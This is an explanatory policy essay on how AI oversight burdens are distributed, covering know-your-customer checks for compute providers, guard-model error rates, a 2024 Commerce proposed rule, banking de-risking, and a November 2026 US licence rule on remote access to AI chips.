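# Who bears the burden of AI oversight and monitoring

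## Background: the kinds of AI monitoring and the burdens they create

AI oversight and monitoring are the checks that companies and governments use to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some identify who is buying chips or renting processing power. Others record what people type into a chatbot, block certain requests, or examine how a developer tests and uses its own models. The usual justification is that a strong model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and that a provider who knows its customers and watches for misuse can prevent some of this. The checks also create burdens, which here means any inconvenience or loss they cause. A student may have to upload an identity card, a start-up may have to wait for approval, and a security researcher may lose an account because a filter misclassified the work. People disagree about whether these burdens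 fall on those who could do the most harm or on those least able to refuse them, and the answer depends largely on where in the industry a check is applied.

### From chip to user

An AI product reaches its user through a chain of companies. At the top, firms such as Nvidia and TSMC design and make chips. Compute providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure install the chips in data centers and rent out the processing power, or compute. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral use compute to train models and then sell access to them. Business customers usually get that access through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model that the provider runs. A business customer may be a bank or a two-person company with a tutoring app, and the people who use its product are the end users. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026),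 which extracted the ties between companies from more than 13,000 public documents, describes a network rather than a chain because one firm often holds several roles. Google, for example, makes chips, rents out compute, trains models and sells applications.

Each link suits a different check because different information is available there. Governments can restrict which buyers, in which countries, may have advanced chips, and compute providers can find out who their customers are. The second check is modeled on know-your-customer (KYC) checks in banking, which require a business to establish who a customer is before and while serving them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces KYC to rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sketches a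 version for compute. The provider would record the company's name and proof of incorporation, broadly what it wants the compute for, details of anyone to whom it sublets, and every grant or refusal of access. The provider would check the customer again if its usage stopped matching the stated purpose.

A compute provider can do much of this monitoring without reading a customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data, which providers largely hold already, would probably show whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it has used. To learn what data a customer trains on, the provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data.

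Model developers are in a different position because prompts and answers pass through machines they control or rent. In misuse monitoring, a provider uses automated tools and human reviewers to check prompts, outputs and accounts for forbidden use. The second Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats this monitoring as a key part of know-your-customer (KYC) practice. It calls for monitoring to identify both malicious users and vulnerable ones whom a system may be harming psychologically. It also acknowledges that monitoring can obstruct researchers who attack a model to find its faults, and that skilled abusers avoid detection by spreading their work over several accounts. A guard model, a separate model that checks whether prompts and answers are harmful, can do much of the routine work.

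Business customers are closer to the harm than developers are, but often less able to prevent it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes them as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. End users know best what they intend to do with a model, but may not know about faults that someone further up the supply chain has found in it.

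Governments and outside evaluators can also monitor developers. The hard part is monitoring a developer's internal use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Internal use involves no customer relationship, so neither KYC nor ordinary misuse monitoring applies by default. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to legal grey areas and a lack of awareness, and they propose secure infrastructure that would let outside authorities see more of this use.

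### How a filter errs

A guard model can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items it fails to flag. Suppose a guard model with a false-positive rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 25 percent screens 1,000 messages, 20 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 15 | 5 | 20 |
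| Harmless messages | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All messages | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

A false-positive rate of 5 percent sounds small. But harmless messages are so much more common that they make up 49 of the 64 flags, or about three in four. The two rates are realistic enough: Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured 5.7 and 24.9 percent when OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini judged some 1,400 English test items. (About half of those items were harmful, which is nothing like ordinary traffic, so the proportion of wrong flags in the table is purely an illustration.)

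Among the models Hu tested, those with fewer false alarms tended to miss more harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent of the harmless items and missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Both are small open models from 2024, and leading developers could do better today. Purpose-built guard models did better on false alarms, but two of the four still missed 35 and 50 percent of the harmful items.

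Someone therefore has to decide which error is worse, and Hu writes the decision down as a formula. Let π be the share of messages that are harmful and λ the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The cost of a filter is then

R = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate.

For the filter in the table, R is 0.049 + 0.005λ. A stricter filter, with a false-positive rate of 15 percent and a miss rate of 5 percent, has an R of 0.147 + 0.001λ, which is lower once λ exceeds 24.5. A provider who thinks a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm will therefore choose the stricter filter, which will catch four more harmful messages and wrongly flag 98 more harmless ones. R would be the same whether those 98 came evenly from all users or mostly from people writing in a language that the filter handles badly.

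### Burdens, and who is in a position to avoid them

Wrongful flags are only one sort of burden. The others are:

- refused or delayed access to chips, compute or a model
- disclosure of one's identity, ownership or purpose
- storage of one's data, or its inspection by a provider
- compliance work, such as keeping records and answering auditors
- weaker protection, where a filter misses the harm done to some people more often than the harm done to others

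Weaker protection is easy to overlook, since people suffer it through too little monitoring.

The people a check covers, those who pay for it, and those it hurts when it goes wrong can also be different. In a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for compute, the check covers the customer. The provider pays for the staff and software but may recover the money through its prices, including from customers far too small to interest any regulator. An honest company suffers if the provider wrongly turns it away, while the victims of a criminal who passes the check may be people who have never rented compute.

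Some actors can avoid or shift these burdens and others cannot. The most obvious reason is money, since a large firm can hire a compliance department. Another is bargaining power, which a firm gains when others depend on it. Cen and colleagues found that reported business ties are most concentrated in compute and hardware, where 740 companies appear but the ties are as concentrated as if about 18 firms shared them equally. This figure is a rough guide, because they counted ties in public documents rather than revenue and started their search from 36 model developers. Further down the chain, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), developers that bundle their tools with a model can lock in the firms that build on it. A locked-in firm has little choice about monitoring terms, whereas a very large customer may be able to negotiate an exemption.

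A company with its own data centers has no outside provider to check its identity. Heim and colleagues anticipate this and insist that a technology company must not avoid the rules by classifying its compute as internal. To a lesser extent, people can also avoid provider checks if their own machines can run an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer can neither monitor a downloaded copy nor revoke access to it.

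Companies and individuals each have some legal advantages. A company can better afford to contest a refusal, but European data-protection law, as Heim and colleagues note, protects personal data about individuals more strictly than information about firms. Nationality can matter more than either advantage. The KYC program in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, applied only to foreign customers of US compute providers. Language also matters because the people who build and test filters often work in English, as Hu did.

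An actor's position in the chain doesn't reliably indicate any of this. Cen and colleagues ranked the actors in their network from upstream to downstream, and the US military was near the downstream end, close to Uber.

### Two standards for a fair distribution

Nearly everyone who defends monitoring holds that scrutiny should increase with the capacity to do harm. Toh and Jain propose that access to a system should become more restricted as its capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Under their scheme, people could use a modest teaching model anonymously, a stronger research model would require registration and some recording of use, and a frontier model would be open only to vetted organizations, with identity checks and full logs. Heim and colleagues rank customers by the compute they use, rather than ranking systems, and aim their scheme at the few corporations able to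 build or deploy frontier models, to spare small firms and individuals.

Aristotle had a version of this idea, proportional equality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) expresses as a ratio. If one party has the relevant quality in the amount X and another in the amount Y, what they are due, X′ and Y′, should satisfy X/Y = X′/Y′. By this formula, a developer with ten times the capacity for harm should face ten times the scrutiny. The entry adds that the formula works only if one can quantify the factors and bring them to a common measure. Capacity for harm has no unit, so regulators use proxies such as the amount of compute.

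The rival standard is the presumption of equality, under which everyone gets the same share unless a relevant difference justifies an unequal one, and the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the inequality. In *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, Gosepath (2014) requires the justification to rest on grounds that everyone concerned could accept, and he rules out grounds such as ethnicity, social background and language as morally arbitrary. He writes mainly about the distribution of goods, but the argument extends fairly easily to burdens.

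A rule requiring every customer of a compute provider to show a passport or company papers before renting even one chip would satisfy the presumption of equality, since it demands the same of everyone. But it would fail the capacity standard, because a student who rents one chip for an afternoon would have to identify herself just as a company renting fifty thousand would, even though she cannot train a frontier model on it.

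The passport rule may fail both standards if equality is judged by how a check affects people rather than by what the rule says. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2025), a digital-rights group, objects to laws that make all internet users prove their age with an identity document or a face scan, arguing that they burden everyone and shut out the people who rely on the internet most. EFF was writing about age checks, not compute, but the same reasoning applies to the passport rule. Showing a passport takes a minute for a customer who has one, but a customer without one loses access to the whole service.

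The two standards can agree, because the presumption of equality allows unequal treatment when one customer has a greater capacity for harm. They conflict when nobody knows how dangerous a given customer is. A regulator who follows the capacity standard will then use a proxy, perhaps the customer's country, whereas under the presumption of equality, ignorance is a reason to treat customers alike. It is also unclear who belongs in the comparison. The *Equality* entry frames the presumption for the members of a given community, so a government that checks only foreigners can reply that foreigners are not members of its own. The deepest disagreement in the cases about nationality is probably over whether that reply is good enough.

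### The charge against AI monitoring

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early and forceful version of the charge that monitoring falls on the weak while the powerful escape it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of misuse, any more than a pen or a computer, so the only way to guarantee safety is to keep people away from the model and give them a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But he objects that the staff of the few companies that hold the full model keep unrestricted use of it, which gives them an advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. Toh and Jain would answer that publishing the model is worse, since others have stripped the safety training from a large open model for under $200 of compute. That is a good reply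 to Howard's preferred remedy, open release, but it doesn't address his complaint about insiders. Amos Toh (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, has since taken up that complaint in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, arguing that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

Howard was predicting the effects of rules that mostly did not exist yet, so the charge has to be tested against how the checks work in practice. A long list of small customers who have lost their accounts would prove little, because the great majority of customers are small. Someone with no money and no lawyer can still ask a model for help with a cyberattack, so the relevant comparison is between actors with a similar capacity for harm. It would count against the charge if rich and poor customers with that capacity faced the same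 checks, if small firms could get exemptions on the same terms as large ones, or if filters made errors at similar rates for different groups of users. It would also count against the charge if enforcement reached the largest developers, including their internal use, and made them give up something they wanted to keep.

In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two of the world's strongest AI developers had lost some control over whom they could sell to. Companies the government left out were also burdened, because they had to go without the models.

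## Customer identity checks for rented computing power

The White House could decide who got the new models because only a few companies sell access to them. A small number of organizations also control large-scale compute, and researchers and officials have tried to use this concentration to find out who is training powerful models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), sets out a detailed plan. At the time, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could still rent them over the internet, and American providers did not have to verify their customers' identities.

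Some members of Congress wanted to ban renting computing power to China, but Egan and Heim preferred to identify the customers. Nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, whereas a provider knows how much compute a tenant has used and can cut the tenant off at any time. With information from providers, the government could block a company with military links and leave a harmless one alone. Egan and Heim also feared that a ban would make American providers lose business and push China to concentrate on its own industry. The identity checks were also meant to show officials which companies, including American ones, were training models that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

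### A threshold meant to spare almost everyone

Under this plan a provider checks a customer only if the customer's total compute passes a threshold, which Egan and Heim would have set at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and the sum is simple:

total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second per chip.

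Providers bill by the chip-hour and know which chips they own, so they can already estimate how much computation each customer uses. An Nvidia H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so reaching a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what GPT-4 is thought to have used, would take about 14 million chip-hours. A company with 10,000 of these chips would reach it in 58 days, and a student with one would need nearly 1,600 years.

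Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it. Providers would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off anyone who crossed it without having passed the check. A customer might split a large job among several accounts or providers, as some bank customers break up deposits to stay under a reporting limit. To catch this, providers would have to share information with each other, which US antitrust law may restrict.

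For the few customers above the threshold, the provider would record company documents and the home addresses, dates of birth, nationalities and government identity numbers of key staff and of the people who ultimately own the business. It would report customers to the government only if they fitted a "high-risk" profile. The suggested warning signs include both conduct, such as asking for much more compute than a leading model needs, and associations. A director's current post at a research institution in a "country of concern" could count against a company that had done nothing unusual.

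Egan and Heim wanted the burden to fall only on firms able to absorb it, and estimated that training GPT-4 had cost $50 million. Their scheme would apply to providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft had already called for a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, which suggests that the largest firms did not find the idea threatening. Egan and Heim concede that some specialized models raise concerns about biochemical weapons but need little compute, so their scheme would miss them. More developers would cross the scheme's compute threshold each year because training runs were growing quickly, and better algorithms might force regulators to lower it.

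### What a provider can tell from the bill

The billing and technical data that Heim and colleagues rely on can help distinguish training from ordinary use because the two load the machines differently. Training a large model usually links thousands of chips for weeks, and they exchange data constantly. A model answering users' questions runs as many smaller jobs, and the load tends to rise and fall with demand. The customer normally specifies the chips and the network between them when ordering, so the provider has some idea of the purpose before the work starts.

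These signs are suggestive but not conclusive. Heim and colleagues consider it an open problem to make the classification work against customers who disguise what they are doing. A provider also cannot confirm from such data that a developer ran a particular safety test, although the researchers hope that "confidential computing" will one day let customers prove such things without revealing their code. The distinction has probably become harder to draw since 2024, because much training now consists of a model producing answers in bulk and learning from the ones that score well, which can look a lot like ordinary use from outside.

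Identity checks are a light form of monitoring for the customer. A start-up that rents chips to run an open-weight model reveals its identity and usage, but sending the same work through a developer's API would also expose its prompts.

### The 2024 proposed rule

The Commerce Department's version had a different origin and a much wider reach. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, President Trump had ordered the department to make providers identify foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could catch up. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, added the training of large models. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two in one proposed rule. Providers would have had to:

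- collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet address from applicants, work out which of them were foreign, and verify the identity of those who were, along with any foreign individual who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it
- keep these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it
- make foreign resellers of their services run the same checks, and drop within 30 days any reseller that failed to put its faults right
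- report within 15 days when a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model with potential for cyberattacks, giving the estimated number of operations, the dates, the chips and any theft of the developer's models in the previous four years
- certify every year that the program was up to date, and count the customers they had been unable to verify.

The identity check had no compute threshold. It covered free trials and services that have little to do with AI, such as those that store copies of web pages close to readers. This makes sense for the first of the two aims, since a hacker can do serious damage from one cheap server and the size of the bill is no guide to the danger. Only the requirement to report training runs depended on a model's size or capability, and Commerce postponed defining that threshold.

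The department made some concessions to customers. It dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers because it considered this unduly burdensome, and it told providers to plan for redress when a legitimate customer failed the check. But it also proposed a power to bar or restrict all customers from a country where a significant number of people used American servers for attacks. These measures would last up to a year and could be renewed.

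President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. This removed the basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers, but the identity check rests on Trump's own 2021 order. That order depends on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which now runs until April 1, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a summary of the official notice. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity-check half of the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal appears stalled rather than abandoned. A separate US licence rule for remote use of AI chips has been in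 effect since November 2026.

### Who would have carried the load

The rule never took effect, so the only evidence about its burdens is its text and some forecasts, several of them from firms that wanted to stop it. The text alone shows how differently the two schemes would treat the same customers.

| Customer | Egan and Heim | Department of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Student abroad renting one server | no check | identity verified |
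| American start-up renting one server | no check | basic details, and a check that it is American |
| Foreign company renting compute for a frontier model | identity verified | identity verified, training reported |
| American company renting compute for a frontier model | identity verified | basic details, and a check that it is American |
| American company training in its own data center | left for further study | nothing |

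The Commerce Department estimated that between 25 and 1,837 providers would be affected, at a yearly cost of between $270,672 and $171.7 million. These ranges are so wide that they mostly reflect how little it knew about the market. The department observed that four large providers dominate, but it reached the upper estimate of 1,837 firms by counting every American telecommunications reseller. Of these resellers, 99 percent are small businesses, and the department admitted that most probably don't resell cloud services. It considered exempting small firms but decided against it because attackers could switch to the exempt ones. That reason is respectable, but the decision means that a firm with ten employees would need a written program, secure storage for customers' details and an annual certificate, as Amazon would.

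The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group made up mostly of small and medium-sized firms, told Commerce that its cost estimates were far too low. One member estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. Commerce spreads one-off costs over ten years at an interest rate of 7 percent, which turns $1 million into about $142,000 a year. That is fairly close to Commerce's own upper estimate, which averages about $93,000 per firm. The member had good reason to guess high, but either sum would be negligible for a large provider and might equal the salary of a small provider's best engineer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses of all sizes, also asked for a proper assessment of the cost to small firms.

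Commerce offered two ways to reduce the burden, each with a drawback. A reseller could adopt its supplier's program instead of writing its own, but many suppliers compete with their resellers, and the coalition warned that a reseller who passed on its customers' details might lose those customers. A provider could also win an exemption from the identity checks by running a program to detect and deter abuse, which was the approach the Chamber preferred. The Secretary of Commerce would decide after consulting the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence services, and would give credit for voluntary cooperation with law enforcement. Firms that already employ security teams and lobbyists would presumably have found it easier to win an exemption, even though Commerce promised to take a provider's size into account when judging its program and wanted an industry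 consortium to share its tools with smaller providers. An exempt provider's customers would have avoided the identity check, but the provider would have done more automated analysis of their accounts and possibly disclosed more about them to the police.

The rule draws an odd line between foreign and domestic customers. It defines a "United States person" as any citizen or permanent resident, any company organized under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A Brazilian student in Boston would therefore not need verification, but would need it after returning to São Paulo. The coalition objected that a provider cannot know who is foreign without checking everybody. Commerce denied that Americans would need verification, but its draft also required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, which lends the objection some support.

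People living under repressive governments would have had the most to lose. Commerce's list of covered products included proxy services, which hide a user's location, but it was unclear whether these included the virtual private networks that many dissidents rely on. Dissidents who could not safely give their names might have lost access to the service. A foreign intelligence agency could have passed the check with forged papers or a front company, and several people who commented on an earlier draft told Commerce that skilled attackers would get around it. In 2023, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse, a finding the coalition quoted. If the committee was right, most of the burden would have had no benefit.

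Egan and Heim's threshold resolves nearly all these complaints, because students, dissidents and small web hosts use far too little computing power to reach it. Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition for the same reason, since the customers it covers run jobs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a convincing answer to the charge that KYC for compute must burden the weak, provided that the government keeps the threshold high and doesn't use the same rule to hunt for hackers.

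Customer identity checks are a weaker answer to the other half of the charge, that the powerful escape oversight. When Meta trains a model in its own data centers, it is not a customer, so the checks don't apply. Egan and Heim thought it might be desirable for large technology companies to monitor their own use, but they left the matter to further research and doubted that existing legal authority covered it. The Commerce rule did cover some close partnerships. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own compute. The company would have to report the deal if it had reason to think the credits would go toward training a large model. The same deal with an American developer would not have required a report, although several of the strongest developers are American companies with this kind of backer.

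The Biden administration's AI order separately required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs to the government themselves. Heim and colleagues saw compute providers' records partly as a way to verify these reports, and they wanted to extend customer identity checks to domestic customers working at the frontier of AI. The reporting requirement ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

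### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO 2020) examined what 11 banks spent in 2018 on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of the cost on average. Total compliance costs were about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, but fixed costs would produce this pattern almost anywhere.

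Customers can lose more from identity checks than their banks do. When a check costs more than an account earns, or an account might attract a regulator's attention, the bank's cheapest option is to close the account, a practice known as de-risking. In a survey of banks along the Mexican border, the GAO (2018) estimated that 80 percent had limited or refused accounts for customers considered at high risk of money laundering, because those customers drew closer official scrutiny. Many small businesses there deal legitimately in cash. A World Bank (2015) survey of the remittance market found that more than a quarter of the money-transfer firms that responded could no longer get banking services. Migrants depend on such firms to send money home, and some have trouble opening their own accounts. The European Banking Authority's (2022) opinion on de-risking includes asylum seekers among the people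 affected.

Charities working in war zones have the same problem. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the issue, about two-thirds of American charities that work abroad reported difficulties with banks. Most were delayed transfers and extra paperwork, and closed accounts were much rarer. The US Treasury acknowledged in its 2023 *De-Risking Strategy* that charities and small money-transfer firms were among the hardest hit, and it named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions. So few of the banks' refusals depended on evidence that a particular customer had done anything wrong.

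Large banks have been punished, though often late. Egan and Heim recount that banks widely ignored the reporting rules for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion after failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts, and avoided a criminal conviction by promising to reform. TD Bank, by contrast, pleaded guilty in 2024, paid about $3 billion and accepted a cap on the growth of its American retail business. According to the Justice Department, TD had left $18.3 trillion of customer activity unmonitored over six years, a period when a charity could lose its account on suspicion.

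How much of this would carry over to compute depends on the threshold. In a survey that the coalition cites, banks put the cost of a single customer review at between $500 and $4,500. Even the higher figure is less than a hundredth of one percent of the $50 million that Egan and Heim associate with GPT-4, so no provider would turn such a customer away to save the cost of checking. But for a customer who pays a web host $10 a month, the $39 that Commerce allowed for a check would take almost four months' revenue. Under the Commerce rule, therefore, checks on small customers would be expensive relative to the revenue they bring in, as they are in banking, while Egan and Heim's plan would avoid this problem.

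The comparison with banking also fails for the largest companies. Banks check for criminals among their customers, and although HSBC was negligent, the drug money belonged to someone else. In AI, several of the biggest compute providers train frontier models themselves or own large stakes in companies that do. Under a scheme copied from banking, Google would report on the customers who rent its compute, but nobody would report on Google's own use. Heim and colleagues suggest counting a company's internal compute as if a customer had rented it. This would bring Google under the rules, but Google would be verifying its own compliance unless someone outside the company did the checking.

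## The November 2026 US licence rule for remote use of AI chips

The Commerce Department has not finished its 2024 proposal for identifying cloud customers, but in November 2026 it used its power over exported chips to reach some of the same customers. Since November 19, a foreign data center can need an American licence to rent out machines it already owns, under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the bureau issued the rule without first asking for comments. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

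Chinese companies have been unable to import certain AI chips since 2022, but they could still rent them abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a January 2009 opinion that export rules did not cover computing power provided over a network. A company in Johor, Malaysia's main data-center state, could therefore buy thousands of Nvidia chips and rent all of them to Alibaba. The new rule keeps much of that opinion but requires a licence for the chips themselves, both when they are sold to a data center that will serve Chinese companies and when a data center later switches to such customers.

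A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so a Chinese company renting compute in Virginia apparently needs no licence. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export-control law to remote access. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers are also trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

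### Which customers count

A seller needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed group has more than 20 members and includes China, Russia and Iran. In January 2025 it also included Haiti and Lebanon, though neither is suspected of training frontier models. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese, even if its managers are independent. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking who will use the compute.

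Officials decide applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold or resold. A data center that takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its machines needs a licence then, even if it bought them second-hand. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In practice the bureau is threatening to cut off their supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deals contestable, so operators who believed they were obeying the law may also have to defend those deals.

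The licence requirement for serving these companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos a user sees next. The bureau's reason is that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, names Sea Limited, a Singapore internet company, and TikTok's local operations as likely beneficiaries. The exception therefore most helps large consumer platforms and the data centers that host them, and does not help a small Chinese lab that only trains language models. TikTok's founder, ByteDance, also trains AI models, and the same chips can be used for both recommendation and training.

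### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast a chip can work:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

The speed is the theoretical maximum, with each multiplication and each addition counted separately. Nvidia lists its H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros, which the export rules do not count. Without the shortcut the speed is half that, about 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip works twice as fast. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie on an earlier rule, equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each, which is close to the H100 figure.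 The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore about 760 H100s.

That isn't many chips. At the practical speed used earlier, 760 H100s would need a little over two years to do the arithmetic that went into GPT-4. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center. The threshold is still far too high to directly affect a student or a start-up renting a handful of chips.

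Egan and Heim's threshold counted the total operations a customer had run, while TPP measures capacity at a given moment. A Chinese company with 700 H100s would stay under the new threshold even if it kept them for three years and did more computation than GPT-4 required. A company with 800 would exceed it immediately, whatever it used them for, unless the recommender exception applied.

Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the licence requirement if the buildings are "linked", meaning that a network lets them share resources and balance work as a single whole. Suppose a Chinese customer rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but together they provide 12.7 million and need a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest, and identifies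 the threshold and the method of adding up sites as issues for industry to raise in its comments. If the total also combines different customers, 100 small Chinese firms renting eight H100s each would exceed the threshold too. A data center would then have to trace the ownership of customers who are individually far below the threshold.

### Two data centers in Malaysia

Under the rule's other main requirement, anyone who ships advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs a licence, whoever the final customers are. No licence is needed if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller reports the transaction.

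In a hypothetical case, a Malaysian company and an American company each plan to install 2,000 H100s in their own data centers on the same street in Johor.

| | Malaysian owner | American parent |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in the chips | seller needs a licence | no licence by destination, but seller reports |
| Renting 1,000 chips to a Malaysian bank | no further licence | no licence |
| Renting 1,000 chips to a Chinese AI lab | licence for this use | licence for this use |
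| Renting 1,000 chips for a Chinese shop's recommender system | no licence for this use | no licence for this use |

The restriction on Chinese customers applies to the American parent too, but it can buy chips to serve everyone else without US permission, while the Malaysian owner needs permission even to serve a Malaysian bank. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Since the two data centers have the same chips and the same capacity for harm, the difference in treatment is fairly strong evidence for the charge that powerful actors get lighter treatment. However, the exclusion depends on nationality rather than size, so it covers a small American operator but not a Malaysian conglomerate.

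The bureau justifies the licences for the five countries by a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with someone else. It restricts Chinese customers for the broader reason that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, presents the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments, and discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. (The US government now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".) In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John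 Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, called the rule an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands".

The rule's summary gives no reason for excluding American buyers. The most likely reason is that the government has more power over them, since it can demand records from an American parent, fine it and prosecute its managers at home. The presumption of equality allows different treatment based on a relevant difference like this. But an American head office is weak evidence that chips will stay where they should. Garekar reports that Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations over server purchases includes Super Micro, an American supplier that is also under scrutiny in the United States. A Malaysian company could in principle offer much of the same assurance by opening its records to inspectors, but the exclusion depends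 on where the parent has its headquarters.

### Objections from the countries affected

Malaysia has complied with the rule but disputes some of the reasons for it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the rule and promised to inform all 117 approved data-center projects once the requirements are clear. He expects more identity checks on customers from outside the United States. But he had received no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had traded or re-exported chips illegally, and he wanted to see shipping records before making accusations.

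The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was firmer on December 1, accepting American conditions on American companies but refusing any that would stop Chinese or other foreign firms from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described a condition that American companies send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The rule's summary contains no such condition, so he may have been talking about a separate demand in the negotiations.

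Singapore's ministries have been more guarded. They told reporters they were studying the rule and exploring "trusted access" for Singapore companies, which suggests they want local firms to be able to qualify for easier treatment. The home affairs ministry has also complained that American investigators gave it little help with its own chip cases despite repeated requests.

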